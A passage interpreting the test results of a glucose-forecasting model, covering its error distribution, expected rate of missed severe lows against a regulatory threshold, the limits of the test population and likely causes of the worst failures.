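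The RMSE is about the same as that of the best model in *MetaboNet-Bench*, so the forecasts are competitive overall. The errors have a heavier tail than normal errors with the same RMSE, which would have an expected shortfall of 58 mg/dL.

A patient who gets a forecast every five minutes can expect a missed severe low about once every 17 days, if real use resembles the test. The interval runs from about once a week to once every two months. A regulator who required a rate below 1 in 10,000 couldn't approve the model on this evidence, because the highest rate in the interval is five times that. The limit of 1 in 6,700 for lows mistaken for highs still allows one every 23 days.

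The row on the source of the tests shows that all the other rows apply only to adults with pumps, so a doctor who treats children or patients who inject insulin would need another test. The developer will probably learn most from the description of the worst cases. Three of the four missed lows probably share a cause, so the developer could add a warning when a patient's heart rate shows unrecorded exercise and then test the new version on other patients.
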